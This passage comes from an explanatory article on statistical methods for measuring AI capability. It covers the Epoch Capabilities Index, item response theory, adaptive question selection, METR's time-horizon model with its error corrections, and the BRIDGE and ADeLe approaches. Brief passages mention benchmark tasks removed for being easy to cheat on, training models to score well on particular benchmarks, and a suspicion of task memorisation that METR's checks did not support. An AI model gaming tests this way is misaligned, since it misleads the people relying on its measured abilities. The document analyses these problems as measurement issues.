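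However, the result is sensitive to the choice of connecting models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82% on GSM8K, the same as Llama 3.1-8B, and 4% on OTIS Mock AIME, a difference of one percentage point. Replacing Llama 3.1-8B with it moves o1-mini from 4.5 to 5.6. Using the March 2023 version of GPT-4 instead would make the slope negative, because it did slightly better than GPT-4o mini on GSM8K (92%) but much worse on OTIS Mock AIME (1%). A fit to 1,324 scores is much less sensitive to any one of them, because it is a compromise among many connecting models and benchmarks.

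### Benchmarks on which nearly every system fails

The example is fragile largely because the connecting models score close to zero on the harder test. Ho and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their results. They have few high scores on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat lower end of the curve. They think this probably makes those benchmarks look somewhat harder than they are.

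Low scores can show that a benchmark is well above the systems' level, but not how far above. If ten systems all score zero, a difficulty five units above their level fits almost as well as one ten units above, because the predicted scores are close to zero in both cases. Without a penalty, the best-fitting difficulty for ten exact zeros is infinite.

The penalty makes the difficulty estimate finite, but the estimate depends on the penalty's strength. Suppose ten systems with capability 2.5 all score 0 on a benchmark whose slope is known to be 2. The software minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared difficulty.

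| Penalty strength λ | Estimated difficulty | Predicted score of the ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 1.5% |
| 0 | infinite | 0% |

Every row uses the same data. A stronger penalty lowers the estimated difficulty, which reduces the overestimate, although Ho and colleagues still expect an overestimate with their penalty. If the penalty also flattens the slope, it can raise the estimate instead. For example, if a system with capability 2.5 scores 2%, the implied difficulty is about 4.4 with a slope of 2, but 6.4 with a slope of 1.

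Results from more systems that score near zero on a new benchmark would add little to the estimate of its difficulty. The estimate becomes reliable once some systems score fairly well and those systems' capability can be estimated from other benchmarks. Until then, the benchmark's difficulty is much less certain than the capability of a model with many middling scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

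Epoch AI keeps a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, these models score 1.81 and 2.65, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. GPT-4's 1.60 then converts to 125 and Claude 2.0's 1.40 to 120, close to their values of 125.7 and 119.9 in an early version of the index.

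Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same formula, but it is now fitted with a Bayesian model that produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The published score is the average of the range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition.

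The new fit also assumes less random variation in scores near zero than in the middle of the scale, so the difference between 1% and 3% counts for more than it would under ordinary least squares. It starts with all difficulties within a very wide range equally plausible, so no penalty pulls the estimated difficulty of a hard benchmark towards zero. Epoch AI also replaces scores of exactly 0 with 0.1%, which partly determines the estimated difficulty of a benchmark that every system fails. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

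Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

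Epoch AI reports that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points. The first model in the reasoning series, o1-mini, has an index score of 136.6, and a line rising from there by 14 points a year reaches about 165 in September 2026. The interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, a width equal to more than four months of progress at that pace.

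Because the software fits all the data together, a new result for one model can change the values of others. In its high setting, o3 scored 144.3 in the early version of the index. It scored 147.1 in the later trend data, after both the data and the method had changed. The difference equals more than two months of frontier progress, so values from different editions are not safe to mix. One reader asked in the discussion under the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, how Epoch AI would keep the scale stable once current benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

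The choice of benchmarks also affects the values. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* keeps the same two anchors but gets different values. It uses a larger set of benchmarks and leaves out eight that people find easy. It also treats each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's values are therefore closer to best-obtainable capability than to capability in one fixed context. Indexes can also disagree about whether two models are equally capable. Zvi reports in the November 2026 newsletter issue *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI but is three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

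Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results or train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the first problem but help less with the second, because a model trained for a benchmark will do well on it no matter who runs the test.

### What results on single questions add

The Rosetta Stone method and the ECI use only average scores, which don't show how a benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. Suppose several systems each score 4% on a new benchmark of 100 questions. They may all have solved the same four easy questions, with the other 96 far too hard for them. Or all 100 questions may be equally hard, with each system solving a different four by luck. Under the Rasch model, a system one logit more capable will still score about 4% in the first case, but about 10% in the second. The average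 is the same in both cases, but a table of results on individual questions would distinguish them.

Fitting benchmark averages also makes the weighting arbitrary. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its influence on the fit, even though the questions and answers stay the same. A benchmark with 50 questions counts as much as MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000. If the analyst fits individual questions instead, it makes no difference which benchmark a question belongs to.

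The gain from using results on single questions is not always large. In the Rasch model, if every system has attempted every question, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the table about a system's capability. Which questions a system solved starts to matter when slopes differ or cells are empty. Ho and colleagues chose averages because results on single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks and difficulties. They regard question-level data as a promising next step.

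### Choosing questions to suit the system

Once an analyst knows the difficulty and slope of every question, a new system need not answer them all. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose the questions during the test. They first fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. To test another model, the software estimates its capability after each answer and then asks the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer will narrow the estimate:

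information = α² p (1 − p)

A question provides the most information when p, the model's chance of answering correctly, is 50%, which happens when the question's difficulty equals the model's estimated capability. With a slope of 1, such a question provides 0.25 units of information, while a question three logits harder provides 0.045. One well-matched question therefore provides more information than five of the harder ones. Doubling the slope quadruples the information at p = 50%, so the software avoids questions with low slopes, on which strong and weak models do about equally well.

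Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six other models, using 61 to 94 training snapshots of each. They compared it with randomly chosen questions, scored either by the percentage correct or by the two-parameter model. To check whether the scores apply beyond a single benchmark, they used a model's position on one benchmark to predict its position on another that tests similar abilities. They also measured how much the scores jumped from one snapshot to the next.

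| Method | Error in predicted rank, 10 questions | Error in predicted rank, 500 questions | Variation between snapshots, 10 questions | Variation between snapshots, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, two-parameter scoring | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, all three methods predict ranks about equally well, so the adaptive method helps rank prediction mainly by reducing the number of questions needed. Even with 500 questions, choosing them adaptively halves the variation between snapshots, while two-parameter scoring alone does not reduce it. Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 with a wrong answer key on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

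These results come from older benchmarks and from models still in training, and the method depends on the original 102 models. The fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of those 102 models solved. A much stronger system would quickly reach these questions, and the software could not rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

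They also fitted each benchmark separately, because one scale for all six gave worse results. Their success is therefore evidence for estimating difficulty within a benchmark, but not for using a single scale across benchmarks, as the ECI does.

### Using answer probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option. If one model puts 55% on the correct option and another puts 95% on it, both get a 1 in the table for a correct answer, although the second was much surer. Takayama and Shimizu use the probabilities where they are available and right or wrong answers otherwise.

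Both kinds of response enter the same two-parameter model. Let η = α(θ − b) for a given model and question, let W be the number of recorded responses and let Y be their sum, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and, say, 0.95 for a probability. The software searches for the abilities, slopes and difficulties that make the total of this expression over all models and questions as small as possible:

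W ln(1 + e^η) − Yη

For right and wrong answers, minimizing this expression is ordinary maximum likelihood. For a single model and question, the expression is smallest when σ(η) equals Y/W, the average response. The same method therefore works for fractions, without a theory of how the reported probabilities vary. It is called quasi-maximum likelihood for fractional responses, and Papke and Wooldridge introduced it in 1996.

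The method assumes that the probability a model assigns to the correct option equals, on average, its chance of answering correctly. In simulations where this was true, adding models with probability data improved the estimates of difficulty and slope more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. This was partly because Takayama and Shimizu gave the simulated probabilities less random variation than the simulated answers. Adding the noisier right-or-wrong answers to an already precise sample could make the estimates worse, because the method weights every response equally.

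The assumption looks less safe with real data. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right and wrong answers from HELM, another public collection of results, they found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two sources. The method is also least useful for many of the strongest current systems. Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before it answers has no direct probability for each option when the question ends.

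### The circularity objection

Critics can object that this approach is circular. It rates a benchmark as hard because capable systems fail it, and rates a system as capable because it does well on hard benchmarks. The calculation uses no independent information about the tasks.

Suppose every current model reads diagrams badly. A test with simple diagrams would then get a high difficulty estimate, although most people would pass it. When the first developer fixed the fault, its model's estimated capability would rise as if the model had learned to solve very hard problems. Some real benchmarks are easy for people and hard for models, including the eight that *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* leaves out.

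Part of the objection can be answered by comparison with chess ratings, which are circular in the same way. A player's rating depends on the ratings of opponents, whose ratings depend on those of their own opponents. The equations still have one solution if the scale's zero and unit are fixed and the results overlap enough. The solution also predicts new scores, which could show that it is wrong.

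The more important reply is that the estimates are meant to give only relative positions. Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and that only comparisons between models are meaningful. On this reading, a difficulty of 145 means that a model at 145 should score about 50%, and it doesn't measure how hard the benchmark is for a person. The diagram test is then simply hard for this group of systems. This is a good defence of claims such as "model A is ahead of model B on this mix of benchmarks".

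Epoch AI also makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Relative position does not establish this, because the same data are compatible with different spacings between systems. If the scale used e^C instead of C, steady growth of 0.55 units a year would become growth of 73% a year. Whether progress has been steady or has gradually accelerated therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. A sudden break in the trend is harder to attribute to that choice, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the growth rates just before and after the break by the same factor.

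Adding people's results to the table would bring in some outside information. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this, although it calls putting humans and AI systems on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable". If the order of difficulty is very different for people and AI systems, one difficulty value per task cannot describe both groups.

Even a purely relative scale of difficulty cannot place a task that no system has attempted or rank tasks that every system fails. Estimating how far current systems are from solving such tasks requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the systems' results.

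## Using human completion time as the measure of difficulty

Human completion time measures a task's difficulty without relying on AI results. If skilled programmers need four hours for a task, its difficulty is four hours, even if every AI system fails it or none has attempted it. The diagram test from the circularity objection would count as easy because people finish it quickly, so a model that failed it would look weak.

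Hours and minutes are also units that people understand, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An analyst can also fit each system separately, because human completion times supply each task's difficulty b, which one system's results cannot determine. A new model's results therefore cannot change an older model's estimate, whereas in the ECI they can.

Human completion time can measure difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon on that basis in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In its announcement of the paper, METR reported that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at a software or reasoning task. It suggested that this is because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

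### METR's time-horizon model

METR set out its statistical model in a March 2026 note on the uncertainties in its results. For a task that takes people time t:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is its slope. The formula resembles the two-parameter model, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, but the slope belongs to the system instead of the task. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the logit of success by 0.69β.

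For example, a system might have h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to the values METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its highest-scoring model at the time.

| Task length in human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The logit of 80% is ln 4, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, which gives:

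80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.6, the factor (1/4)^(1/β) is about 0.1, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A system with the same 12-hour horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

METR's suite at the time had 228 tasks: 66 very short ones called SWAA, 157 longer ones (mostly software work) from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research tasks called RE-Bench. A system usually attempts each task eight times, and the software finds the h and β that make the system's results most probable. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks, and each task has a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

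METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It randomly redraws the task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. In its January 2026 update, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, because every redrawn task keeps its recorded human time.

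Fitting each system separately keeps other systems' results from affecting its estimate, but changes to the tasks can still affect it. METR's January update expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR also revised 53 of the old tasks and removed 15, mostly because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the best horizon since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates used somewhat different sets of models.

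### What human time adds to an average score

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, recovers METR's trend without knowing which tasks each model solved. It uses only each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7.

As in the Rasch model, if every system has the same slope and attempts every task, a system's weighted average score alone determines its estimated capability. The human completion times convert that score into a task length and determine how far apart the systems' estimates are.

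That conversion can make modest differences in score look large. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, while Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly double GPT-5's and triple o3's. A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. Other curves produce the same kind of trend, so the logistic formula is not the cause.

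Doubling a horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean doubling capability. Another METR researcher, in a reply to the critical post, agreed that an assistant with twice the horizon may not feel twice as good. Its user would need to step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because there would be more unfamiliar work to check.

### Errors in the recorded lengths

METR pays skilled people to do a task under timed conditions and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody attempted the task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the length. The lengths of the tasks that matter most for measuring the strongest models are mostly estimates. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite.

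METR measured these errors by comparing the times of people who had completed the same task, and by comparing estimates with times measured later. It found that 80% of single human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take a typical expert four hours or 30. Averaging the times of three successful people, instead of using one person's time, reduces the factor of three to about 1.8.

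These errors bias the estimated horizons even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. They weaken the measured relation between length and success, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. At the top of the range, they tend to raise the 50% horizon because the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately overestimates. For example, a system that solves a six-hour task recorded as 18 hours is credited with solving an 18-hour task.

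As a check, METR recorded every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The long horizons are therefore not due to a few tasks whose completion times were greatly overestimated.

The note's other method is simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which makes the errors worse on purpose to find out what they do:

1. The analyst multiplies the recorded lengths by random errors like those already in the data. The setting λ = 1 adds as much error variance as the data already contain. METR created 200 altered datasets for each value of λ and fitted the curve to every one.
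2. The analyst fits a formula to the results. METR assumed that the horizon grows by a factor of e^(gλ), where g is a constant to be estimated.
3. The analyst extends the formula back to λ = −1, which stands for data without errors. The corrected horizon is the original one times e^(−g).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means that adding as much error again raised the horizon by about 57% on average. But the increase in individual datasets ranged from 0% to 150%, and METR says it cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

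SIMEX corrects only for random errors of a known size. If researchers overestimate how long all the long tasks take by a similar factor, the altered datasets contain the same error, so the correction doesn't remove it. In a post on the limits of time horizons, one of the main researchers behind METR's original paper mentions a colleague's concern that such an error could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. The researcher thinks it would matter less for the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

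"Human time" also depends on how times are averaged and whose times are counted. Using the ordinary mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the averages about 25% longer. METR leaves out people who gave up or failed, often for reasons unrelated to the task, and counting their hours as a minimum would lengthen the times further. Top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that this group was very small and drawn from the researchers' own peers. The objection matters most when a horizon is read literally, as the length of job that a system could take over from a typical worker. If another group would have been slower by the same factor on every task, all horizons would change by that factor and the growth rate would stay the same.

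### How the curve and the tasks affect the estimate

Even if completion times were measured perfectly, it would still be necessary to choose the right curve to fit. With a logistic curve, results on easy tasks affect the estimated 50% horizon, and doing better on them can shorten it. Suppose one system solves 90% of 15-minute tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 10.7 hours. A second system solves 95% of the 15-minute tasks and the same 80% of the one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls more between the two task lengths, so its curve is steeper and crosses 50% at about 3.4 hours.

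The effect also appears in real data, which have many more points, but it is milder. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter.

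METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that average the results on tasks of similar length. Across these, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Giving all models a common slope predicted results on unseen task families best, and it reduces the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes. After the SIMEX correction, the four versions with a usable 50% estimate agree much better, ranging from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes.

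A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the curve. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Using only the private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from excluding the five public RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

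This might suggest that the newer model had trained on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at optimising programs, which these tasks involve. If so, both horizons are correct for the same model, but on different mixes of tasks.

Earlier horizon estimates also depended on small numbers of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours. Its 50% horizon, estimated from the fitted curve, was 59 minutes.

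### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Two tasks can take people equally long and still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. METR's formula does not include such differences, but they are included in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The reanalysis uses Bayesian item response theory and gives each task its own slope. It models a task's difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of its human completion time, plus a random deviation.

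One standard deviation of that extra difficulty equals a 4.7-fold change in task length. For AI systems, a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard as an ordinary 4.7-hour task, and one that is a standard deviation easier is as hard as an ordinary 13-minute task.

Errors in the human times account for part of this spread, because the reanalysis treats recorded lengths as exact. If the errors simply add to the real differences in difficulty, METR's figures allow a rough correction. For tasks with estimated lengths, errors would account for nearly half the variance, leaving a standard deviation of about threefold. For tasks that one person completed, the remaining standard deviation would be 3.8-fold.

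Human time can still correlate strongly with difficulty overall despite the 4.7-fold spread. If tasks were distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 20 hours, human time would explain 81% of the variance in difficulty. Among tasks between one hour and 20 hours, it would explain only 24%.

METR's data show a similar pattern. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, a reader calculated that human time explains 83% of the variance in average success, but 51% when the very short SWAA tasks are excluded. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of task lengths always lowers this share. That is correct, but it also means that human time is more useful for distinguishing GPT-2-level tasks from Opus 4.5-level tasks than for telling which of two day-long tasks is harder.

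The reanalysis distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two horizons are equal at 50%, because the effects of unusually easy and unusually hard tasks on the average success rate cancel out. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

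According to the reanalysis, the typical horizon is roughly ten times the marginal one, and METR's published 80% horizons are too long by about that factor because METR computes something close to the typical horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal version. METR fits the curve to the results on all tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so variation in difficulty already flattens it. For example, if each task had a slope of 1 and difficulty varied by the 4.7-fold standard deviation, a curve fitted to the pooled results would have a slope of about 0.7. The reanalysis's author then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon.

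Kwa also compared figures for one model, which he thought was Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. He expected that modeling the errors and the variation better would put the marginal horizon above METR's figure.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal version is the right one to report. His Bayesian model used only tasks with measured human times, and for recent AI models it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real variation in difficulty.

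**Checking the tenfold gap by hand.** The effect of the difficulty spread is largest if every task has the same, extremely steep slope. A system with horizon h then solves every task whose equivalent length is below h and fails every other task. The typical 80% horizon is h itself. For the marginal horizon, 80% of tasks must have an equivalent length below h. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the marginal horizon is:

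h / 4.7^0.84 = h / 3.7

With a common slope, the gap is therefore at most about 3.7-fold, so the spread in difficulty alone cannot produce a tenfold gap. Flatter slopes make the gap smaller because they also shorten the typical horizon. With a slope of 1, the typical horizon is h/4, the marginal one is about h/7, and the gap is about 1.7-fold.

Differences in slope could explain the rest of the gap. Suppose 30% of tasks have such low slopes that every system has about a 50% chance on them, however short they are. To reach an overall success rate of 80%, a system must solve about 93% of the others. If the others have very steep slopes, the marginal horizon becomes h/4.7^1.47, a gap of nearly tenfold. If 40% of tasks had such low slopes, no length would be short enough for 80% success. The reanalysis estimates a separate slope for each task, so differences in slope could plausibly explain the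 larger gap. But it would be odd for every system to have a genuine 50% chance on some short tasks, and the cause might instead be faulty tasks or slopes that the data barely determine.

A more direct check is to look at success rates among tasks of similar length without assuming a particular curve, which gives the marginal horizon for the tasks in the suite. One method in METR's March note does almost exactly this. Before any correction for errors, it gave an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 70 from the logistic formula. There is no sign of a tenfold overstatement, at least on METR's own tasks.

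### BRIDGE

Instead of starting from human times, *BRIDGE* estimates difficulty from AI systems' results and then converts it into human time. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, wanted to avoid the cost of timing people for every new benchmark. Their method has three steps:

1. They fit the two-parameter model to one response matrix that covers METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. About half the cells contain results.
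2. They use METR's timed tasks to fit a straight line between estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line explains 81% of the variance.
3. They use the line to predict human times for the untimed tasks. A system's 50% horizon is the predicted time for a task whose difficulty equals its capability.

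On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, its predictions matched human annotators' broad time categories better than predictions by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro did. Both are useful tests because neither benchmark's human times were used to fit the line. The Cybench result is weaker than the 92.3% figure suggests, since the predictions explained only 45% of the variance. The researchers also had to exclude the Cybench tasks that no model solved. BRIDGE therefore loses one main advantage of human time, which can rank tasks even when no system can solve them.

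Liu and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, the model they rank first, has a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. They also estimate that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every six months across models. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they use METR's times to convert their results into hours. The estimates also depend on indirect links between benchmarks. No model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet has results on METR's tasks in their data, and Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified, so its horizon in hours depends on older models that attempted both sets of tasks.

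METR's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Different settings and tasks may explain much of the disagreement, but the direction of BRIDGE's regression could contribute too. Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, which is the right direction for estimating how long an untimed task would take a person. A time horizon requires the reverse prediction, of how difficult tasks of a given length usually are. When a line explains 81% of the variance, predicting difficulty from time gives a steeper conversion, in which each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.74. This would multiply the horizon of a system three units above the average METR task by about 1.8 and shorten the doubling time from six months to about five.

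### What METR can still measure

By early 2026, the strongest models could do most of METR's tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and the curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon predicts 37% success at that length. The suite therefore had almost no tasks on which such a model would nearly always fail, and the lower half of the model's curve was mostly extrapolation. Such results can support a lower bound on the horizon much better than an upper bound. As in the Rasch model, a system that solved every task would have no finite estimate.

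In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answers that the tasks are exhausted only at the 50% level and leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right that an 80% horizon of an hour or two lies well inside the range of METR's tasks. But METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The METR author warns of this in the post on limitations and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR's suite is too small to measure very high reliability. The same author estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

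METR has since published new results, which appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, and if their errors are as large as in the old suite, a horizon of a week could be far off even with enough long tasks.

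The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, for which human completion time is a less useful measure of difficulty. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. To place such a task on the time-horizon curve, METR would need a clear standard for success as well as a human completion time.

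A horizon also applies only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it. According to METR's limitations post, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR repeated the analysis for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This comparison counts against using METR's horizons to predict how much of an ordinary research job a system can do, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the tasks and the ways of judging success were different.

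METR has also tried a measure that does not require pass-or-fail tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The comparison still depends on human time, because METR assumed that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. It got that figure from interviews with two contributors and an estimate by an AI model.

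## Rating what each task demands

A human completion time is a single number, so it doesn't show why a system fails. A system that fails a four-hour task might lack the chemistry knowledge, lose track of its plan or misread a diagram. Suppose raters have scored many tasks for how much of each ability they require. If the system succeeds on tasks that need a lot of chemistry but little planning, and fails most tasks that need a lot of planning, then poor planning is the likely cause, and the system will probably fail other planning-heavy tasks too.

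Like human completion times, ratings do not depend on other systems' results. Raters can also score a task that no person or AI system has attempted, and an analyst can then predict whether a given system will succeed at it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four abilities. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is too low, although it meets the other three demands.

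### The ADeLe rubrics

Their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), uses 18 rubrics. Each rubric describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover volume and atypicality, which also make a question harder. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so human time is one of the 18 demands. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared online or in textbooks. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

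Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on their levels. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics much as these people do, but the ratings still may not capture what makes a question hard for an AI system. Zhou and colleagues say the levels have no ground truth, and they use successful prediction as further support for the ratings.

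### From ratings to a capability profile

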